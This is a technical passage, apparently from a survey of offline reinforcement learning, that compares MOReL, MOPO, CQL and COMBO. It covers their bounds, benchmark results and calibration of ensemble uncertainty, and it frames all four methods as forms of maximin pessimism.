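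They then build a pessimistic copy of the learned model. Known pairs behave as the learned model predicts, but every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. In the theory, κ equals R_max, the size of the largest possible reward, so staying in HALT is as bad as receiving the worst possible reward forever. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the best policy in this pessimistic model. In the truck world, if a detector marked loading from A as unknown, the false plan would lead to HALT and the algorithm would choose the two-step plan.

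How much can a policy lose because of HALT? Let T be the number of steps before the best possible policy, acting in the real environment, first takes an unknown action. Up to then, the real and the pessimistic run can proceed alike. From then on the real run could at best collect R_max at every step while the pessimistic run collects −R_max, a difference of 2R_max / (1 − γ), discounted by γ^T. Kidambi and colleagues' full bound on the shortfall of the learned policy π̂ against the best policy π* is

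J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e + 4R_max/(1 − γ) · D₀ + 4γR_max/(1 − γ)² · α + 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T].

Here e is the planner's shortfall in the pessimistic model, and D₀ is the error in the learned distribution of starting states. More data reduces D₀ and α, and a better planner reduces e. The last term remains as long as the log lacks actions that the best policy takes.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, so returns lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy reaches unknown territory immediately, the last term is 200, the full range of returns, and the bound is vacuous. The term falls to 73 if the policy gets there after 100 steps, and to 1.3 if it gets there after 500. Even a small model error loosens the bound considerably, since α = 0.001 makes the third term about 40.

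Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method could do much better in the worst case. Their example is a corridor with a reward at the far end, where only one of three actions in each state leads forward. The log contains the first step forward, one step back and the reward at the end, but nothing from the states in between. For γ = 0.99 the corridor has 47 states, which the best policy crosses in 46 steps. A learner that has to guess needs at least 10,000 steps on average if the actions are labelled unfavourably, and by then discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing.

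In general, both the unavoidable loss and MOReL's upper bound grow in proportion to the share of (discounted) time that the best policy spends on state-action pairs missing from the data. The two match except for a constant and a logarithmic factor, which together come to about 37 for γ = 0.99. The result still shows that some of the loss comes from gaps in the data and that no algorithm can remove it. Kidambi and colleagues' claim of near-optimality applies to this worst case, and gives little indication of how MOReL compares with other methods on an ordinary problem.

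The practical version replaces the guarantee with a measure of disagreement among four networks, each trained from different random starting weights to predict the next state. The detector measures the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated run ends with a low reward. The threshold is the mean disagreement on the logged data plus a tuned number of standard deviations. Simulated runs can last for 400 or 500 steps, compared with one or five in MOPO.

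In an experiment on Hopper, the accuracy of the estimated return depended on the threshold. With the threshold at a tenth of the largest disagreement found in the log, the estimate was far too low: the learned policy had a return of 1,315 in the pessimistic model and 2,082 in the actual environment. With the threshold at the largest disagreement, the returns were 3,543 and 3,596. At five times that level, the estimate was too high, at 3,246 against 3,028, and with no detector it was 3,656 against 2,810. The pessimistic model therefore gave a lower bound, as the theory requires, only when the threshold was strict enough, and there is no way to determine from the log how strict it must be.

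### A choice between two plans

Suppose that plan 1 has a predicted return of 8 and no uncertainty, while plan 2 has a predicted return of 12 and an uncertainty of 0.5, all from a single step. Suppose also that there is no discounting.

| Rule | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 8 | 12 | plan 2 |
| λ = 5 | 8 | 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 | plan 2 |
| λ = 10 | 8 | 12 − 5 = 7 | plan 1 |
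| HALT above 0.3 | 8 | reward before the uncertain step, minus the cost of HALT | plan 1, if HALT costs enough |

The choice changes at λ = 8. The right λ depends on how wrong the model is. If plan 2 is really worth 11, setting λ to 10 gives up 3 units of return unnecessarily. If it is really worth 7, a λ of 5 leads to the worse plan, because the penalty of 2.5 is smaller than the overestimate of 5.

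Under the HALT rule, plan 2 keeps the reward it earned before the uncertain step. If it earned 3, plan 1 wins even without a HALT penalty. If it earned 9, the penalty must exceed 1 for plan 1 to win. This is why Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered in their experiments. Nearly all the reward in their walking and running tasks comes from moving forward, so a run that stops early already loses most of its value. They leave open how much the size matters elsewhere. Stopping early is safe in a task that gives most of its reward on arrival at an uncertain step, but if a task penalizes every step, stopping early could be attractive unless the HALT penalty is larger than the penalties avoided.

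With a threshold of 0.6, the HALT rule would not penalize plan 2 and would choose it at its full value of 12. MOPO's penalty does not jump at a threshold. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The counterargument is that MOPO relies on the size of u everywhere, even far from the data, where u is least trustworthy, while HALT uses only which side of the threshold a pair falls on.

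### The benchmark results of 2020

Both groups tested on D4RL, a collection of logged datasets for simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. On twelve datasets from three walking and running tasks, MOPO had the highest average score on six. It did best on logs that mixed data from many stages of a policy's training. On logs from one half-trained policy, it did worse than methods that stay close to the data. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the recorded actions.

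MOPO's result on a Hopper log that includes expert data fits poorly with the theorem. MOPO scored 23.7, while the same method without a penalty scored 56.0 and imitating the log scored 111.9. If u bounded the error and were small on the log, as the theory assumes, MOPO should have done at least roughly as well as the recorded policy.

Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL on the same twelve datasets, against 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for a method that lowers Q-values. In a separate comparison on 20 datasets from four tasks, MOReL had the best result on 12 and the strongest earlier algorithm on 5. These early figures reflect the implementations as much as the two ideas. In a table published in 2026, MOPO's average on these tasks is 70.3, nearly double the original. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers one likely reason,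 having found that much longer rollouts combined with larger penalties usually improve performance, although the usual advice was to keep rollouts short.

### Whether spread measures error

Both methods depend on an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. But they can agree on a wrong answer if they share a bias, as the two halves of the data did in Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation.

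Researchers use three main measures of spread. MOPO takes the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. This is mainly meant to capture randomness in the environment, but a deterministic simulator has none, so any spread the networks predict there must come from their own errors. MOReL takes the largest distance between any two networks' mean predictions, which measures disagreement more directly. The third measure, the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, combines predicted randomness with disagreement. In a test on Hopper, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that the ensemble's variance followed the model's true error most closely.

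An ensemble may not be necessary. Benechehab and colleagues replaced MOPO's ensemble with a single network and got better D4RL results. Their network predicts the parts of the next state one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. This matters when the parts are linked, as when the state contains both the sine and the cosine of the same angle. They attribute the improvement to calibration, meaning the predicted uncertainty matches the actual size of the errors.

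### A walking robot, trained from an hour of data

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied the penalty to a real four-legged robot, ANYmal D, rather than a simulated benchmark. Their model has five prediction heads on a shared recurrent network, and the disagreement between the heads serves as u. The policy trains on 100-step rollouts in the model, twenty times as long as MOPO's longest benchmark rollouts. They trained a walking policy without a physics simulator, using about one hour of recordings from the real robot, or 180,000 transitions, and then ran it on the robot.

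They also compared several values of λ, using data from an expert walking policy:

- With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model by exploiting its errors. In the test it collided with things or could not walk.
- With λ = 1, rewards rose steadily in the model and the policy also walked well in the test.
- With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still.

The useful range of λ was thus narrow, with a factor of four between values that made the policy reckless and values that made it too cautious to act. Li and colleagues acknowledge that λ may need tuning for each task. The hour of real data also came from a robot that could already walk and never fell during the recording. The penalty kept the new policy within this region of stable walking, which explains how so little data could be enough, but also means that the experiment provides little evidence about learning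 from poor logs.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the uncertainty estimates from the team's released code and trained model. The spread ranked errors well over 100-step rollouts, where its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 (1 would be a perfect ordering). But the spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors fell within it, compared with the 68% expected if it were a calibrated standard deviation.

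Much of this gap arises because the code averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to every head. This keeps the predictions from drifting apart, even as their average becomes less accurate. When Singh let each head continue from its own prediction, the share of errors within the spread rose to 33%. The shared network also contributes, because the heads cannot disagree about information it fails to pass on.

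MOPO's bound adds up one-step errors along the simulated path, so the spread u only has to cover the error of each step, not the accumulated error. But Singh found that the spread was too small even for one step in every ensemble tested, so the theorem's assumption fails here. The penalty can still be useful, because a larger λ makes up for a u that is too small by a constant factor, and good ranking puts the largest penalties in roughly the right places. This is probably why a carefully tuned λ worked on the robot. Singh's tests covered one robot with one gait and did not train a policy, so they don't show how much the poor calibration harms a policy's performance.

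MOPO's original measure would have done worse with this code. Singh shows that the training loss is lowest when each head predicts a standard deviation of zero. A penalty based on those predictions would shrink during training, whatever the model's real errors.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, provide partial support from outside the original team. They had to rebuild the offline method because the released code covers only training with fresh data. In simulation, they found that a higher λ narrows the gap between a policy's reward in the model and its reward in the simulator. *WOMBET* (2026) applies the penalty in a controller that replans as it goes. Its proof of a lower bound on the true return still relies on the original assumption that ensemble uncertainty is at least as large as the model's error everywhere.

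### Cutting rollouts short in 2026

Later methods have adopted MOReL's idea of stopping rollouts where the model becomes unreliable, sometimes for new purposes. Zymla and colleagues use it while training the dynamics model itself, stopping each simulated rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold, because long rollouts early in training consist mostly of accumulated error. This reduced the number of rollout steps by 72%, and the resulting model predicted 160 steps ahead slightly better than one trained on fixed-length rollouts. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's truncation when making an existing policy more robust. Without truncation, the resulting policy did worse than the original. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the reward penalty but still ends rollouts at an uncertainty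 threshold.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace ensemble disagreement with a different way of detecting model errors. They do so because ordinary networks predict sudden changes poorly, such as when a foot touches the ground. If the foot either slips or holds, a network trained to minimize squared error predicts something in between, which never happens. Several such networks may well predict the same impossible average, and their spread would then not reveal the mistake.

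Their model instead gives each combination of state, action and next state a number called an energy, which is low for plausible transitions and high for implausible ones. To predict, it searches for a next state with low energy. If the lowest energy it finds is above a threshold, the model treats the action as unknown, the rollout ends, and all later value counts as zero. This works like a HALT state that adds no further penalty, which should be enough on these tasks for the reason Kidambi and colleagues gave.

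The detector is useful only if it picks up small departures from the data, and random noise would produce false states that are too easy to recognize. Fang and colleagues therefore train the model to recognize false next states that resemble real ones. They compress each recorded next state into a few numbers, change those numbers slightly and convert the result back into a state.

Below the energy threshold, the method also applies a soft penalty based on how much the estimated Q-values differ across the ensemble. The bound on its shortfall has two parts. The first adds up the uncertainty that the best policy meets inside the trusted region, as in MOPO. The second is 2R_max / (1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy ever leaves that region, which resembles MOReL's last term but does not shrink if the policy leaves late. The combination weakens MOPO's main assumption, because u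 has to bound the error only where the energy is low, and the model has data there.

Fang and colleagues report an average D4RL score of 80.8, against 70.3 for MOPO and 80.0 for the strongest earlier method in their comparison. The lead over that method is small, and they took most of the competing scores from other papers. The change in assumption matters more, although the new assumption still depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

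## The value approach: underestimate actions the data do not support

MOPO and MOReL both need to estimate where their dynamics model is wrong. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, has no dynamics model. It learns Q-values directly from the log and makes them low for actions the log does not support. CQL was designed to stop a kind of error that spreads through ordinary Q-learning.

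### How one overestimate spreads

If action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′, then under the Bellman equation Q(s, a) should equal r plus γ times the value of s′. Ordinary Q-learning repeatedly adjusts its estimates to fit this equation, and takes the value of s′ to be the highest Q-value of any action there. The log may contain no example of that action in s′.

Suppose the truck's log contains driving from C to A, driving from A to B and loading at B, all with the package waiting at B. Loading at B while the truck is at A is worth 0, but the log has no example of it. A neural network may well estimate 1, because loading at B is worth 1 when the truck is there. With γ = 0.9, the update for driving from C to A then gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of the correct 0.81, so the estimate for a recorded action is now wrong too. If the network had estimated 1.2, the detour through A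 would get 1.08 and look better than driving straight from C to B, which is worth 0.9.

In this example the error shrinks by a tenth with each step back. It can also grow, because a network's estimates for similar actions tend to rise together. If a recorded action earns nothing and leads back to the same state, and the network always rates some worthless unrecorded action there 20% higher, each update multiplies the recorded action's Q-value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An initial estimate of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 updates, although the true value is 0.

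An agent with access to the environment would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it. Kumar and colleagues point out that these updates evaluate unrecorded actions but never unrecorded states, since every s′ comes from the log. CQL therefore corrects values only at recorded states, although the finished policy may reach others when it runs.

### Three terms

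CQL repeatedly looks for the Q-function that minimizes

α · [ (average Q-value of the policy's actions) − (average Q-value of the recorded actions) ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²,

where all the averages run over recorded states. The target is r plus γ times the value of s′ under the current policy, computed with the previous estimates.

The first average lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy being learned would take, and the second raises the Q-values of actions in the data. These effects cancel if the policy chooses each action exactly as often as it appears in the data. The squared term fits the Bellman equation, and α sets how much the averages can distort that fit.

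The upward push may look odd in a method meant to be pessimistic. Without it, a large enough α makes every single Q-value too low, which is more caution than the learner needs. What matters is that the policy as a whole is not overrated. With the upward push, the guarantee covers only the policy's expected value in each recorded state s:

V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q̂(s, a) ≤ V(s),

where V(s) is the value that the policy really has. This holds with high probability if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the log. Individual Q-values can still be too high.

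On three datasets for the simulated Hopper robot, the full objective underestimated the policy's value by 43, 11 and 7. Without the upward push, it underestimated the value by 151, 23 and 157. The resulting policies were also worse, clearly so on two of the datasets, where the return fell from 1,563 to 865 and from 1,866 to 1,028.

### Two actions in a table

The effect is easiest to see when the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Let b(a | s) be the share of the recorded visits to s in which the log shows action a. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

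Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1 ).

Take a state with two actions, where the policy mostly prefers what the data mostly avoid:

| Action | Policy | Data | Change in Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.8 | 0.2 | −α(4 − 1) = −3α |
| second | 0.2 | 0.8 | −α(0.25 − 1) = +0.75α |

The policy's value changes by 0.8 × (−3α) + 0.2 × 0.75α = −2.25α, so the policy is not overestimated even though the second action is. The value of the recorded behaviour does not change, because 0.2 × (−3α) + 0.8 × 0.75α = 0.

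In general, the policy's value falls by α times the sum of (π − b)² / b over all actions. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the policy matches the data. The reductions add up over time, so a policy that departed from the data this much at every step would lose 225α in total with γ = 0.99.

Kumar and colleagues show that CQL therefore looks for a policy whose return, as estimated from the log, is high after subtracting a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. Suppose the targets for the two actions are 10 and 8, and the episode ends after either one. With α = 1, the policy with the highest penalized value takes the better action only 36% of the time. With α at 0.2 or below, the policy with the highest penalized value always takes the better action.

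One weakness of the formula is that the penalty depends on shares and not on counts. An action with a share of 0.2 receives the same penalty after ten recorded visits as after ten million, when hardly any doubt about it remains. Kumar and colleagues account for counts in their proof, where the required α falls with the square root of the number of visits, and they describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records. A second weakness is that the required α grows without limit as the policy approaches the recorded behaviour, because the penalty vanishes there while the sampling error remains.

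The practical algorithm also departs from the formula by replacing the average over the policy's actions with a soft maximum, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), which pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current Q-values. An action with a Q-value 2 units above another's gets about seven times the downward push. The lower bound then holds only if the policy changes slowly, so the policy's learning rate is a tenth of the Q-function's.

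### An action the log never shows

If action a never appears in state s in the log, then b(a | s) = 0 and the formula divides by zero. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every action has some data in every recorded state. The truck's first log violates this assumption in every state because it contains only one action per state. Almost any robot log violates it too, because a robot rarely repeats exactly the same motor command.

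The objective goes wrong on unrecorded actions because they have no target to fit, so nothing offsets the term that lowers their values. If the policy gives such an action any probability, lowering its table entry always improves the objective, which therefore has no minimum. If the policy gives it zero probability, the entry stays at its starting value.

A neural network changes this because it has no separate entries. Lowering its estimate for an unrecorded action also moves its estimates for similar recorded ones, and those do have targets. A toy case shows the result. Let a model have a single adjustable number w, and let it rate a recorded action at w and an unrecorded one at 1.2w. The target for the recorded action is 1, and the policy always takes the unrecorded one. CQL then minimizes

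α(1.2w − w) + ½(w − 1)²,

which gives w = 1 − 0.2α. With α = 1, the recorded action's estimate drops from 1 to 0.8 and the unrecorded one's from 1.2 to 0.96. Both values are finite, but the recorded action is now underrated and the unrecorded one still ranks first. A more flexible network could lower the unrecorded action alone. How far an unsupported value falls thus depends on how the network generalizes, and the table's formula can't predict it.

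Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions, and to neural networks in an idealized regime where each small training step is nearly linear. The bound then holds on average over the recorded states rather than in each one, and α must also cover errors from the function being unable to represent the true values. These proofs still divide by b(a | s). Kumar and colleagues leave open a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks.

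The evidence for such networks is therefore experimental. Reinforcement learning methods commonly guard against overestimation by training several Q-networks and using the lowest of their estimates. With twenty networks, the lowest estimate still exceeded the policy's true value by about 2,500 to 885,000 on the three Hopper datasets, and with two networks the largest excess was 26 trillion. BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, overestimated by 4 to 1,400. Only CQL's estimates were below the true value on all three datasets. The test involves a single simulated robot, but the differences are very large.

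A second test suggests why restricting the policy is not enough. On a log from an expert, BEAR's Q-function rated the best of several random actions above the recorded ones. The gap widened during training, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL's Q-function generally rated the recorded actions higher.

### COMBO: the same pressure on simulated states

CQL learns nothing about states outside the log. To fill this gap, *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) combines CQL with a dynamics model, as in MOPO, but without MOPO's penalty on uncertainty. The model simulates short runs from recorded states. COMBO lowers the Q-values of state-action pairs that the policy visits in these runs, raises those of recorded pairs, and fits the Bellman equation on a mixture of both.

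Let ρ(s, a) be how often the policy visits a pair in the model, b(s, a) how often the log contains it, and f the share of the mixture that comes from the log. If the policy itself generates the simulated runs, the table's formula becomes

Q(s, a) = target − α · (ρ(s, a) − b(s, a)) / (f · b(s, a) + (1 − f) · ρ(s, a)).

The experiments use f = ½. The Q-value of an unrecorded pair that the policy visits then falls by exactly 2α, so there is no division by zero. The penalty is also smaller. If the state in the two-action example is equally common in the log and in the model, the first Q-value falls by 1.2α, the second rises by 1.2α, and the policy's value falls by 0.72α instead of 2.25α.

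But COMBO lowers the value of every unrecorded state-action pair by the same 2α, whether the model is nearly right there or badly wrong. MOPO is designed to penalize pairs more where the model's error is larger. COMBO's α has to be large enough to cover the model's errors overall.

COMBO's lower bound is also weaker, because it holds only on average over the starting states. COMBO can still overestimate the value of a state that is common in the log but rare for the policy. Yu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over CQL because it avoids needless caution in familiar states.

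Their policy-improvement guarantee compares the learned policy π̂ with the behaviour π_b that produced the log. With probability at least 1 − δ,

The learned policy π̂ satisfies J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where π_b is the behavior policy and ζ = f · (sampling error) + (1 − f) · (model error) − α · C / (1 − γ).

The sampling error shrinks with more data but grows as π̂ departs from the recorded behaviour. Both error terms contain a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, while the corresponding factor in the last term is 100. The proof assumes that the average penalty on π̂ exceeds the penalty on the recorded behaviour by a positive number C. If the last term outweighs the errors, ζ is negative and the new policy is a real improvement. The choice of f lets the learner rely on the recorded data when the model is poor, and on the model when data are scarce.

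Yu and colleagues suggest making α large enough to outweigh the errors, but this has a limit. Returns are bounded, so the improvement can't keep growing with α. C has to shrink as α grows because a stronger penalty pulls the learned policy back towards the logged data. The theorem identifies what an improvement depends on, but it doesn't give a number that a learner can rely on.

### Why its designers distrust uncertainty estimates

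Yu and colleagues tested MOPO's uncertainty measure, the largest predicted spread in the ensemble, on two tasks that require behavior unlike the data. In one, the data come from a robot learning to run, but the reward is now for jumping. In the other, a four-legged robot must run at an angle. On both tasks, a linear fit using the measure predicted the model's true error poorly.

COMBO did better than the uncertainty-based methods on these tasks and on a third, where the log rewards a robot arm for opening a door and the new task is to close it:

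| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumping (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| running at an angle (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| closing the door (success) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

CQL's weak results on jumping and door-closing support the case for simulated states. The evidence against uncertainty estimates is less complete. The test covers only one measure of uncertainty, and other measures ranked errors fairly well in the tests on Hopper and the walking robot described earlier. The comparison also doesn't show that bad uncertainty estimates caused the lower scores, and Yu and colleagues call them only a possible main reason.

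### Choosing α without the environment

No single value of α suits every problem. In the table's formula, α is measured in units of return, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the same α a tenth as strong. Kumar and colleagues used 0.5, 1 and 4 for Atari games, with the highest value for the smallest dataset.

For robot tasks, training adjusted α using a budget τ for the gap between the soft maximum and the Q-values of recorded actions. α rises when the gap exceeds τ and falls when it is smaller. On a maze task, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5. Choosing τ is then difficult. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, Q-values learned from human demonstrations sometimes rose above one million.

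Both failures are visible in the predicted Q-values, so Kumar and colleagues could reject these settings without running the policy. Checking Q-values is useful for catching gross errors, but it can't be used to choose the best of several plausible policies. For the policy's learning rate, however, they compared how well the resulting policies performed.

COMBO chooses its setting automatically from a small set of candidates. It picks the one with the lowest value of the bracketed term, which is the average Q-value on simulated pairs minus the average on recorded ones. Unlike the tuning of MOPO and MOReL, this needs no test runs. However, in any single fit, a larger α can only lower that difference or leave it unchanged, so the rule tends to pick the most cautious candidate and cannot detect excessive caution.

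*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines overfitting and underfitting for conservative methods, mostly using CQL, so that practitioners can tune these methods from the fixed dataset, much as in supervised learning. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares the predicted values of the starting states with the returns in the log and finds that CQL's predictions are the closest. This is a sensible test for runaway estimates, but the logged returns come from the old behaviour, so accurate predictions for a much better policy would not match them either.

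Test runs of the policy show that α matters. *DAIL* (2025) varied it on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. On one task, the score was between 56 and 58 for α from 0.5 to 2, but only 44 at 0.2, 45 at 5 and 36 at 10. A user without test runs would have to choose a value in that range by luck or by rules like those above.

### From record scores to a standard baseline

CQL's original results were strong for 2020. On D4RL logs from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods. It gained most on logs that mix good and bad behaviour. On a Hopper log of random and expert actions, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. In the largest mazes, where a robot must join pieces of different recorded routes, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored 0. But on six of eight tasks with a robot hand, every method, including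 CQL, scored below 10.

COMBO averaged 66.8 on the twelve walking and running datasets, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 64.4 for MOReL. Yu and colleagues count COMBO's result as the best on nine of the twelve, but simply imitating the logged actions scored slightly higher on one of those nine.

In work from 2025 and 2026, CQL is mostly a baseline for new methods or a component of them. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the conservative objective but compute the target from several recorded steps instead of one. This brings the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour and reduces excessive pessimism. They report consistent and significant gains over one-step methods on D4RL. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) adds CQL's two pushes to a method for teams of agents.

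Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, applies this idea to agents that must handle a new task without practice, and compares overall scores with CQL's in the experiments on low-quality data. In one experiment, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset and sought policies that reach two different goals. The ordinary method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal, while the version with conservative values reached both.

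Researchers still have to tune CQL's α before comparing other methods with it. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), which argues that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount, first tried α values of 0.5, 5 and 10. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment using records of 129,000 patients, used α = 4 and also tried values from 0.5 to 8. No choice of α can solve the problem of confounding. If doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the records, even a well-supported action can have a misleading value.

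A reported win over CQL also depends on how well CQL was run. *RankQ* (2026) could not reproduce published scores for CQL and its successor Cal-QL with the original setup. In two environments, making training more stable required larger batches, lower learning rates and a limit on the size of each update.

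## The case that all of them follow one worst-case rule

A safe learner withholds actions, MOReL ends simulated runs, MOPO deducts from rewards and CQL lowers Q-values. All four may be following a single instruction, which is to prepare for the worst world that the log leaves possible. Let C be the set of consistent models, and J_M(π) the return that policy π would have if model M were true. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case value

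W(π) = the lowest J_M(π) over all models M in C.

Researchers in both fields describe their work in roughly these terms. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) call pessimism the field's fundamental principle and explain it as considering worst-case outcomes where data are missing. Aineto and Scala also use the word "pessimism" for the strict end of their set of action models. In *Action Model Learning Guarantees*, Juba (2024) presents offline reinforcement learning as the analogous approach and cites MOReL and MOPO.

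Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the methods follow one rule, but a short argument also supports the claim. Suppose a method estimates each policy's return and guarantees that the true return is at least that high. The learner cannot tell which of the models consistent with the data is true, so the guarantee must hold under all of them. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the worst-case value, W(π). Methods with this guarantee differ in how far below W(π) their estimates fall, if at all.

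### Exact agreement in the symbolic case

Aineto and Scala build the worst case into their definition of safe learning. A learned model counts as safe only if each of its transitions (a state, an action and the resulting state) is also a transition of every consistent model. They reason that the true model is unknown but must be one of the consistent models.

They then prove that the safe learner's model contains exactly the transitions that all consistent models share. This means a state satisfies the learned preconditions exactly when every consistent model allows the action there and predicts the same next state. The strict preconditions ensure that every transition in the learned model appears in all consistent models, as in the safety proof described earlier. The learned model also contains every transition that all consistent models share, because it is itself consistent with the logs.

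The result extends from single actions to whole plans. If a plan works in every consistent model, it works in the safe model, which is one of them. Conversely, suppose a plan works in the safe model. All the models start in the same initial state. If they are in the same state before some step, then every model permits the plan's next action, because the safe model does, and the action leads to the same next state in all of them. By induction, the plan ends in the same state in every model, so it reaches the goal in all of them.

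If success is worth 1 and failure 0, then W is 1 for every plan that is valid in the safe model and 0 for every other plan. A planner that searches only the safe model is therefore solving the maximin problem. An adaptive policy could not guarantee more, because if it succeeds under every consistent model, it also succeeds under the safe one, so the safe model must contain a valid plan.

In the truck example, the first log leaves four possible sets of preconditions for loading at B. The truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is "package on the truck". With a discount factor of 0.9, the two candidate plans have these returns:

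| True preconditions of loading at B | Load at once | Drive to B, then load |
|---|---|---|
| truck at B, package at B | 0 | 0.9 |
| truck at B | 0 | 0.9 |
| package at B | 1 | 0.9 |
| none | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Worst case** | **0** | **0.9** |

A learner that settles on either of the two permissive descriptions chooses the false plan, while maximin chooses to drive first.

The maximin rule and the safe planner behave differently when no safe plan exists. Every plan then has a worst-case value of 0, so maximin ranks a reckless attempt equal to doing nothing. The safe planner reports that it has found no plan. To get the same behaviour from maximin, we would have to assign failure a lower value than inaction.

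The rule's caution depends on which models are in the set. If each state-action pair could behave in its own way, the two truck logs would prove only the six pairs they contain. The language of preconditions and effects excludes many of those possibilities, which raises the number of proven pairs to ten. Juba gives a more extreme case, in which the logs do not record which steps were instances of the same action. Each step might then be a different action, so a safe learner could usually permit an action only in the exact state where the log shows it.

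### The truck with a HALT state

The safe truck model is easy to rewrite as a MOReL-style process. The process has the 12 states of the truck world plus HALT. A state-action pair that the safe model permits leads to the predicted state, and every other pair leads to HALT. After the model learns from both logs, 10 pairs lead to their predicted states and 134 lead to HALT. Of those 134, 114 are impossible in reality and 20 would have worked. Reaching a goal state earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while each step in HALT incurs a penalty of κ.

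If κ is 0, a policy that reaches the goal in n proven steps has a return of 0.9^(n−1), and every other policy has a return of 0. The best policy is then the shortest plan in the safe model, if there is one. If κ is 1, loading from A gives a reward of 0 at the first step and −1 at every later step, for a return of −9, while driving first has a return of 0.9.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its true return only because of errors in the distribution of starting states or in the predictions for known pairs. Both errors are zero here because the learner knows where the truck starts and the proven predictions are exactly right. With an exact planner, their bound on the learned policy's shortfall also reduces to a single term, which depends on when the best policy first needs an unproven action.

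MOReL can also be read as a maximin rule over all environments that match the learned model on known state-action pairs and behave arbitrarily on unknown ones, with no reward below −R_max. In the worst of these environments, every unknown pair leads to a permanent trap with the lowest possible reward, which is HALT with κ = R_max.

The match is only approximate when predictions for known pairs may be off by a distance α, because MOReL plans with the learned predictions rather than the worst ones within α. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, an α of 0.001 allows it to overestimate a return by about 20. The practical version is an even rougher approximation because its detector tests whether four networks agree, and these are a tiny sample of the models that fit the log.

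The HALT process also has no counterpart to "no plan found". After the first log, the safe model permits no action when the truck is at A with the package on board. Every policy in the HALT process then ends in HALT, but the optimizer still returns one.

### Maximin over a set of dynamics models

Some reinforcement learning methods apply the maximin rule directly. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a given set. The standard objective, given in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), is to maximize the lowest expected return over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, links such problems to stochastic games by treating the probabilities as if an opponent picked them.

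Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, learn the set from a log. They start with a class of candidate models that must contain the true one, and find the candidate that makes the data most likely. They keep every candidate whose predictions are close to that one's on average over the log, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models they kept. They call the remaining candidates a version space, as Aineto and Scala do with their consistent action models. One contradiction excludes a model in the deterministic symbolic setting, but random outcomes seldom contradict a model outright, so Uehara and Sun need a tolerance, which shrinks as 1/n for n records.

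Their guarantee uses the same argument as MOPO's, with W(π) in place of the penalized return. If the true model is in the set, then W(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest W. For any other policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − W(π).

The shortfall against π is therefore at most the amount by which the method underestimates π. Underestimating other policies doesn't affect this bound, so the log only has to cover one good policy.

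With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

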